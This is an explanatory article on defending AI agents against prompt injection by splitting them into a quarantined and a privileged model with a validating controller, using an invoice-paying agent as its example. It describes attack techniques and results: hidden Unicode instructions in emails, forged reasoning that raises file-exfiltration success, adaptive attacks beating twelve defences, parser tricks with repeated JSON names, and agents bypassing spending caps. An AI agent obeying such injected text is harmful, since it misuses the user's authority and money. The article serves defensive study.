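# Rule engines, capability checks and cryptographic signing between a quarantined and a privileged language model

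## What does a controller between two language models do?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can take actions, such as sending email or paying a bill. Most useful tasks also require the agent to read text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in an email or web page for the model to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model ignore such instructions, so some designers split the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A privileged model plans the work and requests tool calls, but never reads the untrusted text unchecked. The controller is ordinary software, with no language model inside it, that carries data between the two models, checks it and executes the tool calls.

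### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, any fetched web page and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers add role tags to mark where the user's turn ends and a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give less authority to text under the tool tag. But the tags do not split the sequence into two channels. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

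The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query, the visitor can type a fragment of query language, which the database then runs. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the query before the input arrives, so the database engine cannot parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, and notes that structural separation fixed the older cases where better recognition of bad input had not. Unlike SQL, English has no formal grammar for a parser to work with, and a model's training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear.

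In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some direct evidence of the missing boundary. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put a whole conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, under the user tag. The classifier gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own and 2% of being the user's. If tags governed how a model represents a speaker, the reasoning should have registered as user text. The close study covered one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though tests on other models pointed the same way.

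The same confusion can lead agents to follow malicious instructions. Ye and colleagues had agents with shell access summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a file of secrets. A plain fake user command worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to 56–70% on all the models.

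### The confused deputy

A successful injection makes a chatbot without tools give a bad answer, but it makes an agent act under the user's authority. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat injection as a problem of authorisation rather than of content. Computer security researchers have called this situation the confused deputy problem since the 1980s.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information. Hardy could not find a faulty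 line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable permission to do a particular thing to a particular object. If users must supply a capability for a file instead of its name, they cannot make the compiler write to a file that they have no permission to write to themselves.

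An agent with access to a mailbox is in the compiler's position. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists local files, stored credentials, internal services and tools as things such an agent can reach and an outside attacker cannot. The comparison is imperfect, because in the classic case it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, while with a language model, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), it is unclear what the rightful party meant. The user did ask the agent to read the page. David C concludes that a classical deputy can be fixed but a language model is "inherently confusable", and recommends deterministic safeguards on what the system can do.

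### Twelve defences inside the model

The alternatives are better prompts, better training and filters that detect injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on twelve published defences of these kinds. The original papers reported attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal was carried out) near zero for most of them. The attackers in the 2025 study knew the design of each defence and had ample computing power. In most of the prompt injection tests, they searched for attacks by having one language model propose injections, scoring the target's responses, and having the first model revise its best attempts.

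| Defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attack examples | success in every case tested |
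| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Protect AI | screens text with a classifier | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | screens text with a classifier | above 90% |
| Model Armor | screens text with a proprietary detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input disrupts a secret dummy task | bypassed every time; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's tasks |
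| MELON | reruns the agent with a dummy request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the twelve results come from different benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task, failed against text that presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for that task. The Protect AI detector did not flag a note saying that company policy was to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file, which reads like office routine. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which over 500 participants collectively defeated every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, collectively, 100%.

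Newer models resist attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the attackers also had to conceal the attack from the user. Low rates tend not to last, however. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained attacking model that succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra, where earlier automated methods had scored zero.

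Attackers can also improve their odds by repeating an attack, since sending another email takes little effort. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Some targets therefore resist repeated attacks much better than this calculation predicts, but 63% is still a poor result for a system that pays bills.

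Giving the model its limits as text doesn't help much either. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps. If ordinary code compares the amount with a cap of 5,000, the result for a given amount is the same however an email is worded, provided the model can't rewrite the cap.

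This is a good reason to move the check outside the model, but it doesn't measure how well outside checks resist attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most such systems against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the twelve look strong.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023) first proposed the split into a quarantined and a privileged model in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In his worked example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email.

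The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which may read it because the user wrote it. The privileged model responds with a tool request to fetch one email and assign the result to the name `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and keeps the text in its own storage. The privileged model, which still has only the name, then sends a request to run the quarantined model with the instruction to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email text and sends the combined prompt to the quarantined model.

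An injection can influence the quarantined model at this step. Suppose the email contains an order to delete the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may well try to comply, but it can only produce text. The controller stores that text as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then writes a short sentence for the controller to display, followed by `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the variable with the summary on the user's screen. The privileged model sees only the user's request, two variable names and the notice of completion, so the attacker's words never reach the model that has the tools. The user may still believe the summary, even if an attacker wrote every word of it.

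`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are opaque references, or names for stored values. The privileged model can pass on the names, including in tool calls, but cannot read the values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) restates the pattern with an example in which a quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text. The privileged model puts the reference into a request to send mail, and the controller, which the paper calls an orchestrator, substitutes the real address when the call is made. Substitution hides the address from the privileged model but does not ensure that it is the right one. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, was designed to fix this.

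The controller can also pass the privileged model a value that it can verify. If the quarantined model has to sort an email into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can confirm that the output is exactly one of them before the privileged model reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. An isolated model reads each file and returns true or false. At most, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending an invoice. Dates, names and free text leave an attacker more freedom than true or false, so it is harder to decide when they are safe to read.

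Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model wastes the whole effort. He thought even less of the simpler alternative, asking the user to approve every action, because people who face constant prompts learn to click OK.

### What the attacker has

A claim that a controller is secure means little unless the attacker's abilities are specified. Narisetty and colleagues describe the threat model now standard in this literature. The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the system's design and all its defences, and can adapt over repeated attempts. The attacker does not control the models' weights or the enforcement layer. In a two-model agent, the attacker therefore knows the controller's checks but cannot alter the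 controller or obtain its cryptographic keys.

MELON's result is a reason to assume that the attacker knows the checks. The defence relied in part on a hidden dummy request, and knowledge of the method raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%. A written rule or a public signature scheme has to work even when the attacker can read it.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, argues that we should assume anyone who gets their tokens into a model's input has complete control over what it does next. On this view, a controller treats each output of the quarantined model as though the attacker had typed it, whether or not an email has actually fooled the model.

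The threat model treats the user as trusted, which is a simplification. Willison points out that a user can be tricked into pasting hostile text into a request, which the privileged model will then read. The threat model also excludes stolen signing keys and bugs in the controller. It does cover a supplier's hijacked mailbox, because email text is untrusted even when the address is genuine.

### Three suppliers and an inbox

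On Monday 7 December 2026, a user at a small company tells an agent to pay the invoices in the inbox that are due this week. The company has three registered suppliers, Alder Paper, Brook Couriers and Crane Cleaning. Staff keep the suppliers' names and bank accounts in a register that no incoming email can change. The controller fetches the mail and runs the quarantined model separately on each message that may contain an invoice. Each run returns a handoff, the set of named values (fields) the model extracted.

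| Field | Example value | What an attacker could gain by choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Alder Paper | a fake invoice under a familiar name |
| Amount | €1,240.00 | a larger payment |
| Due date | 11 December 2026 | a place in this week's batch |
| Account number | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 | the money |
| Memo | Invoice 2047 | free text that a person or another model will read later |

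Criminals already commit this fraud without AI. They usually impersonate a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment or alter bank details, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*. Some attacks now target AI agents as well. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received invoices for around $88,000, with a discount about to expire and a fabricated reply chain. The same messages contained instructions for email agents in white one-pixel text, encoded in Unicode characters that a human reader does not see.

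The memo can carry an attack, even though it looks like the least important of the five fields. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, attacked a bank's assistant through the equivalent field, the description on a transfer. They sent a customer €0.02 with a prompt injection in the description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the injection and could then deliver a convincing phishing message.

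The controller must make several checks on each field in the handoff before any money moves. It checks whether the value is well formed. Software can reject an amount of "1,240 or whatever the attached letter requests" without interpreting it. The controller also checks whether the privileged model may read the field. That model needs the due dates to tell which invoices fall due this week, unless the controller compares the dates itself, but it doesn't need to read the memo to pay a bill.

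The controller has to check what a value may be used for, because a correctly formatted account number can still belong to a thief. Permission to show the number to the user on a screen should not carry over to sending €1,240 to that account. The controller also has to check that the value hasn't changed since it was approved. Suppose the user sees the account number and agrees to the payment at ten o'clock, and the controller calls the bank at noon. In between, the number has been in storage and may have passed through other programs, so the controller needs a way to confirm that the digits it sends are the ones the user saw.

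## How does a validator decide that an extracted field is well formed?

The controller receives the handoff for the Alder Paper invoice as text written by a language model, usually in JSON, a notation that pairs names with values, as in `"supplier": "Alder Paper"`. The controller's validator compares this text with a schema, a fixed description of the fields a handoff may contain and the values each may take. It works in six steps, and their order matters because a limit on the amount is useless if a later program reads a different amount from the same text.

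| Step | A value that the step stops |
|---|---|
| Parse the text strictly | a correct handoff followed by "see also the attached letter" |
| Reject unknown or repeated names | a handoff with two account numbers |
| Normalise the characters | "Alder Paper" with an invisible character inside it |
| Check type and range | a due date of 30 February 2027 |
| Check the fields against one another | a total of €12,400 beside a net amount of €1,000 and tax of €240 |
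| Look the value up in trusted records | a flawless account number that is not Alder Paper's |

### Parsing and repeated names

A parser turns the text into named values. A strict parser accepts only a single complete JSON object with nothing before or after it, but many parsers try to repair malformed input. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) cut off JSON documents at ten points and gave the truncated text to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, the parser from LangChain, a widely used agent framework, closed the object and returned 1, while the strict parsers rejected the input. If the quarantined model's output broke off after the first three digits of 1240, this kind of repair could turn a €1240 payment into a payment of €124.

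If a JSON object repeats a name, the validator can approve one value while a later program uses another. The JSON standard recommends that names within an object be unique but does not require it, so some parsers keep the first copy, some keep the last, and some reject the object. Suppose a handoff contains Alder Paper's account number and then, under the same name, a thief's. If the validator keeps the first copy, it approves Alder Paper's number. If the payment program then parses the same text again and keeps the last copy, it pays the thief, though the log shows Alder Paper's number.

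Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared 55 pairs of parsers from deployed software on 22 inputs with repeated or disguised names, such as a name that differs from the real one only in letter case. In 43 pairs, the two parsers read at least one input differently. The researchers wrote these inputs to provoke disagreement, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. Ordinary testing would not reveal the disagreements, because every pair agreed on harmless inputs.

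An attacker still has to get the repeated name into the handoff. The ten models in the same study never wrote one into the arguments of a tool call, even when a document prompted them to. But when a field held JSON text inside a string, the models copied a repeated name into it in 81 of 86 calls. An invoice schema should therefore have no field that a later program will parse again, and the memo should remain a plain string. It is also unwise to rely on the models to avoid repeated names elsewhere, since under the threat model the attacker may have written the whole output.

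Checking the text more carefully does not stop two programs from reading it differently. In a test of 7,412 crafted inputs, the checking program kept the first copy of a repeated name and the executing program kept the last. Without a defence, 361 inputs made the attacker's action run. Strict schema validation reduced this only to 352. Parsing and checking the text once, but then forwarding the original text, left it at 361. No attack succeeded when the software parsed the text once, kept only the fields in the approved schema, and gave the resulting object to both programs.

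In the invoice agent, the code that calls the bank should likewise receive the validator's object, never the quarantined model's text. If that code runs on another machine, the controller must serialize the object again in a format that can be parsed only one way, and protect it from changes in transit.

*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter version of JSON that forbids repeated names but recommends that programs ignore names they do not recognise. Ignoring them lets organisations add fields to a shared protocol without breaking one another's software. A validator has less reason to tolerate unknown fields, because the same developers usually write both the schema and the quarantined model's prompt. An extra field called `urgent_note` suggests that the model has strayed from its task. Dropping the field is safe if it goes no further, but rejecting the handoff also warns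 the developers.

JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, permits undeclared fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers, and every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level.

### Characters that nobody sees

Unicode gives each character a number, called a code point, but some characters can be written in more than one way. The letter é can be one code point or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such equivalents to a single form. The validator has to normalise text before checking its length and content, because some forms of normalisation also turn the wide digits used in East Asian text into ordinary ones. If a later program normalised the text after the validator had approved it, the value could change.

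Normalisation does not merge a Latin A with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026) specifies ways for software to detect security problems of this general kind. The company has only three suppliers, so it would be easier to reject any supplier name containing a character that is not in the register.

Some code points are invisible, and the October campaign against financial controllers used them to hide its instructions. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether models follow such text. Graves asked five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions, with an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and graded 8,308 outputs. Without tools, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 16.9% of the time. With a tool for running Python code, which can decode the characters, the highest rate was 71.2%.

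These averages include prompts with information about the encoding. Without any hint, the models complied 0–11% of the time, even with the tool. An instruction hidden in a memo would probably fail against these models most of the time, but an attacker can include one with almost no effort, and a person reviewing the invoice would not see it.

Bray and Hoffman, in *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, recommend rejecting text that contains a bad code point or replacing the code point with a visible placeholder. They warn that silently deleting an ill-formed part of a string is a known security risk. Deletion can join two harmless fragments into a word that an earlier filter would have blocked. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening AI assistants, replaces control characters with a visible mark but deletes invisible characters that have zero width or reverse the direction of text.

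Their strictest list of acceptable code points isn't enough for this purpose, because it excludes only code points that can never represent useful text and so admits both kinds of invisible character that Graves used. But banning all invisible characters would break some legitimate text, since, as Graves points out, Indic scripts and some emoji need zero-width joiners. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised text, logging whatever normalisation removed, and banning invisible characters in high-risk contexts. An account number is certainly a high-risk context, but a memo in Hindi needs a narrower rule.

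### Patterns, types and ranges

Validators often check text with a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings are acceptable. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, used the pattern `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$` for identifiers. It requires a lower-case letter followed by 2 to 30 lower-case letters, digits or underscores. The `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the string, so the whole string must match. One model returned `888_7th_avenue` for an entity whose name is a street address, and the pattern correctly rejected it. Without the `^`, many matching functions would find `th_avenue` and accept the whole string.

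A JSON Schema pattern can match anywhere in a string, so the schema's author has to anchor it with `^` and `$`. Without them, a date pattern would accept a whole paragraph of instructions that happened to contain 2026-12-11. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so `re.fullmatch` is safer.

The amount needs an unambiguous type. A German supplier may write €1,240.00 as 1.240,00, and a program that expects a decimal point could read 1.240 as one euro and twenty-four cents. The schema can avoid this by requiring whole cents, so the amount becomes 124000. The account number should be a string, even in countries where it consists only of digits, because Bray notes that a sender cannot rely on receivers to treat integers above 9,007,199,254,740,991 as exact.

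Parsers also differ in how they handle types. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested two official software kits for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. One kit converted the text "12" into a number, and the other rejected it. At least one kit accepted the input in 22 of the type tests, and in 21 of those only one kit did.

Python's standard JSON parser accepts the special value NaN, "not a number", by default. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A rule that rejects amounts above 5,000 therefore lets NaN through, while a rule that accepts only amounts above zero and up to 5,000 stops it.

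A validator needs to check a date against the calendar as well as a pattern, since 2027-02-30 matches the pattern but isn't a real date. It also needs to check that the date falls within a range, perhaps from today to 90 days ahead, and send any date outside that range to a person.

An international account number contains two check digits, the 89 in DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00. The validator moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, starting from A = 10, so D and E become 13 and 14. The result, 370400440532013000131489, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid number must. Changing any single digit changes the remainder, because 97 is prime and cannot divide the difference. The test therefore catches the error if the quarantined model miscopies one digit, but it does not catch a genuine account number that belongs to a thief.

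### Comparing fields and consulting the register

The five fields in the invoice handoff give the validator little to cross-check. If the schema also required the net amount and the tax, the validator could confirm that they add up to the total. This would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it would not hinder an attacker who writes the whole invoice and can make the sums agree.

A lookup is stronger because it uses information that the attacker did not write. The controller searches the register for the exact supplier name, since accepting the closest match would treat an invoice from "Alder Papers" as one from Alder Paper. It then compares the account number in the handoff with the one on file. If they match, the controller can use the register's copy for the payment and discard the one from the email. If they differ, the supplier may have changed banks, but a person should check this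 some other way than by replying to the email.

The register contains neither the amount nor the due date, so the company would need purchase orders or contracts to check them.

### Constraining the output or checking it afterwards

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is still writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and chooses from the rest. After `"amount_cents":`, for example, only tokens that continue a number remain. Because ordinary software blocks the other tokens, an injected instruction cannot make the model add a field outside the schema. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relies on model providers' versions of this feature to enforce its schemas.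 The paper uses the term "handoff" for the quarantined model's fields.

Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models without it. The models answered questions in three stages. The prompt for each stage contained a schema written for Pydantic, a Python validation library, and software checked the output afterwards. With no attacker involved, 28.2% of 3,997 attempts failed. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for gpt-5.6-sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the overall rate falls to 9.3% when Haiku 4.5 is excluded.

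In 60.5% of the failures, the model had wrapped the JSON in code-block markers. Removing these markers is fairly safe if the validator then checks everything inside them. But only 48.0% of the wrapped outputs passed after Verma removed the markers, and most of the rest contained a field that was too long.

Some limits were badly chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma rechecked all of the model's stored outputs against more generous limits, its failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A company should measure the memos on its real invoices before setting a limit for the memo field.

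*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, one model produced valid structure on every task, and the other four did so on 11 to 13 tasks (78.6–92.9%). Those four reached 100% with both constraint systems tested, XGrammar and Outlines. XGrammar took 4–8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and had little effect on generation speed. Outlines took 2.0–4.9 seconds on average and slowed generation by 9–13% on four of the five models.

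The content of the output also improved, but less. On a receipt, two of the models had written prices as text, and the constraint made them output correct numbers. In another task, a model had to request a web search and then send an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema permitted a single call. A second model produced both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

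Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing an output format can make a model's answers worse. Three models, each with fewer than 3 billion parameters, worked through 1,000 problems in each of five output formats. Compared with asking for JSON in the prompt, enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%.

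The result is clearer in Ray's calendar test, in which one model received 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every output was valid with or without schema enforcement, but the share of correct tool calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. One 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

Chavan's and Ray's results differ partly because they used different tasks. A schema with room only for the answer prevents a small model from writing out its working, which matters more in arithmetic than in copying a price from a receipt. That doesn't fully explain the calendar result, where the duration was in the request. One of Ray's three models also became more accurate under the constraint. Neither study tested the large models that a company might use to read its invoices. Ray recommends letting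 the model reason freely and imposing the format at the end. A quarantined model could do this by writing notes before it fills in the fields, and the controller would then discard the notes.

A validator is still needed even if constrained decoding works perfectly. Providers support different parts of JSON Schema, and in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests, Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode refused every request that used one common way of listing alternatives. Verma notes that decoding cannot enforce custom cross-field or membership checks. It also has no effect on text that another program changes later. It makes sense to use both constrained decoding and validation, with the controller trusting only the check it performs itself.

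### Rejections and retries

When a handoff fails, a typical program adds the validation error to the prompt and asks the model to try again. Pydantic's error messages normally quote the input that caused the failure. If the controller forwards such a message to the privileged model, the attacker's text reaches that model even though it failed validation. *VATS* (2026) shows that attackers can steer agents through the text of tool error messages.

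A rejection should return a code, such as `BAD_DATE`, from a list the developers wrote in advance. The full text can go into a log that no model reads. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, uses machine-readable error codes and has clients treat an unknown code as a failure. The attacker may still be able to choose which code appears by choosing how the handoff fails, but cannot add words to it.

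Baya, the web agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), applies a similar rule when a program fails. Its planning model receives the old program and a restricted error message. The message may report that the `quantity` parameter is missing, but it may not contain a product review, a username or any other content from the website. This restriction depends on the website's interface keeping such content out of its errors. The paper treats a failure to do so as a breach of contract, which its threat model excludes.

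Each retry also gives the attacker another attempt from the same email. If an injection has a 5% chance of producing a harmful handoff that passes the validator, three independent retries raise the chance to about 19%. Helpful error messages could raise it further, because they could show a model under the attacker's influence how to put a harmful value into the right format. In Verma's study, none of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts passed, but 451 did after up to three retries with the errors included.

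Baya stops after three new plans. The invoice agent could allow one retry and then queue the email for a person. It could count failures per email so that restarting the task does not reset the limit. It should also return the error only to the quarantined model, which has already read the email.

A handoff that passes all six steps can still be false. An invoice for paper that Alder Paper never delivered can contain a well-formed company name, registered account and amount of 124000 cents. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave misleading inputs of this kind outside their threat model. Passing the checks also doesn't show that the user permitted the action, because the validator would accept the same handoff if the user had asked only for a list of unpaid bills.

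## Which fields can the privileged model safely read?

Even a well-formed handoff comes from a model that an attacker may control, and its values could contain a prompt injection. The controller therefore has to decide which of them the privileged model may read. Most useful fields fall somewhere between the single word "true", which could not work as an injection, and a memo, which easily could because it is ordinary text.

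### Four types that may cross

Jacob and colleagues, who first posted their work in September 2025, use each field's data type to decide whether the privileged model may read it. They call this type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may pass on only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans (true or false) and choices from a fixed list. The developer writes the list in advance and vets every entry. Free text stays in the controller's storage, behind an opaque reference.

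The method is useful because an agent with only opaque references can't make decisions that depend on the values behind them. A privileged model that holds only a reference to a due date can pass the date to a calendar, but it can't check whether the date falls this week. If the model may read the date as a number or a choice from a list, it can plan around the date.

A handoff can combine several values in an object or an array. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short to rule out decoding attacks, in which a long series of harmless values could spell out a message.

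They let the privileged model send the quarantined model anything, on the grounds that a model without tools can do no harm. This seems too permissive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model can hide private data in text it drafts, and that text may later leave the company. In the invoice agent, the payment memo could carry such data to the supplier's bank. The quarantined model should therefore receive the suppliers' names, which it needs to choose one, but not their account numbers.

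### Three agents with and without the restriction

Jacob and colleagues built ordinary and protected versions of three agents. The shopping and calendar agents ran on GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing agent ran on GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
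| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to buy a product matching a user's request from WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The attacker added a warning to one review of the right product, claiming that the product was a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page. In the protected version, a quarantined model read each review and returned two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant the review was. The privileged model saw the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page. When a product has several reviews, one hostile reviewer can shift a median only a little.

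The shopping result is weaker evidence of usefulness than it looks. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. The benchmark rewards the agent for buying something that matches the request, so an agent could probably do well without learning much from the reviews. The test therefore doesn't show how much a real shopper would lose if software reduced twenty reviews to two numbers.

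The calendar agent arranged meetings by email. Its quarantined model turned each thread into a list of suggested times, chosen from 63 one-hour slots (nine a day for seven days), and stored the meeting's description behind an opaque reference. The attacker replied to every email with a demand for the user's whole calendar, and the unprotected agent leaked private details in 63% of threads. In the protected version, the model that held the calendar received the list of times, which was enough to find a free hour, and never saw the demand.

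The bug-fixing agent repaired open-source programs from reports written by their users. The attacker appended a request to create an unrelated file, and the ordinary agent nearly always complied. The protected agent's handoff was much more elaborate than the other two:

- one of 52 categories of bug, such as "off-by-one bug" or "race condition"
- one of three sizes of repair
- a list of suspicious regions of code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles

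The controller replaced each file number with the file's path from a list it had made beforehand, so the quarantined model never wrote a path.

This protection reduced the number of repaired bugs from 123 to 81 out of 180. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the role of natural language in real bug reports. For example, a user might write that a function should return an empty list when its input is blank. The handoff can give the function's file and lines and select "missing or incorrect return value", but it has no field for the correct value, so the privileged model has to work that out from the surrounding code.

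The researchers recovered some of the lost information indirectly. A planning model, which had seen only the handoff, wrote three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge that had read the bug report then returned the number of the best plan. The report could therefore influence the repair without any of its words reaching the planning model. The researchers still needed considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs to settle on a schema. They note that 45.0% is close to the 48.0% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved on the benchmark without protection. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a much older model than GPT-5.2, so the comparison also shows how much the restriction lowered performance.

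The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the attack text never reached the privileged model. Each agent faced only one fixed attack text, which would be a weak test of a defence that relied on recognising attacks, but better wording would not have changed the result here. An attacker could still have made the quarantined model return a false score or the wrong lines of code.

### Counting bits

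The four types give attackers very different amounts of freedom, which can be roughly measured by a field's capacity. If the validator accepts N different values, the field can carry at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table lists the capacity of fields from several systems, including the invoice agent with a payment cap of €5,000.

| Field | Accepted values | Capacity in bits |
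|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 |
| Review score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 |
| Calendar slot | 63 | 6.0 |
| Due date from today to 90 days ahead | 91 | 6.5 |
| Amount from 1 cent to €5,000 | 500,000 | 18.9 |
| 64-bit integer | 2⁶⁴ | 64 |
| 30-character identifier | 63³⁰ | 179 |

The identifier may contain any of 63 symbols: upper-case and lower-case letters, digits and the underscore. Each symbol carries log₂ 63, or about 5.98 bits, so thirty symbols carry about 179 bits.

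*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds the same idea into a system called FIDES. FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry, with Booleans below fixed lists and fixed lists below strings. The controller adds each value's type to its security label. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action but refuse an untrusted string from the same email, because the Boolean limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

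The capacities of values sent together add up. One calendar slot carries just under 6 bits, so an array of thirty slots carries 179 bits, the same as the identifier, because both have 63 possibilities at each position. An attacker could assign a character to each possible slot and write a thirty-character message in meeting times. The length of an array therefore matters even when every element comes from a vetted list.

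The controller can reduce the capacity further by sorting the array and removing duplicates, since a list of possible meeting times doesn't need an order. An array of up to five slots then carries about 23 bits instead of 30. An array of any length carries at most 63 bits, one for whether each slot is present.

Repeated questions add up in the same way. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among about a million. If the controller limits the size of each handoff but not how many the privileged model can request, it hasn't limited the total. It needs to keep a running count for each email, and preferably for each sender too, because an attacker can easily spread a message over several emails.

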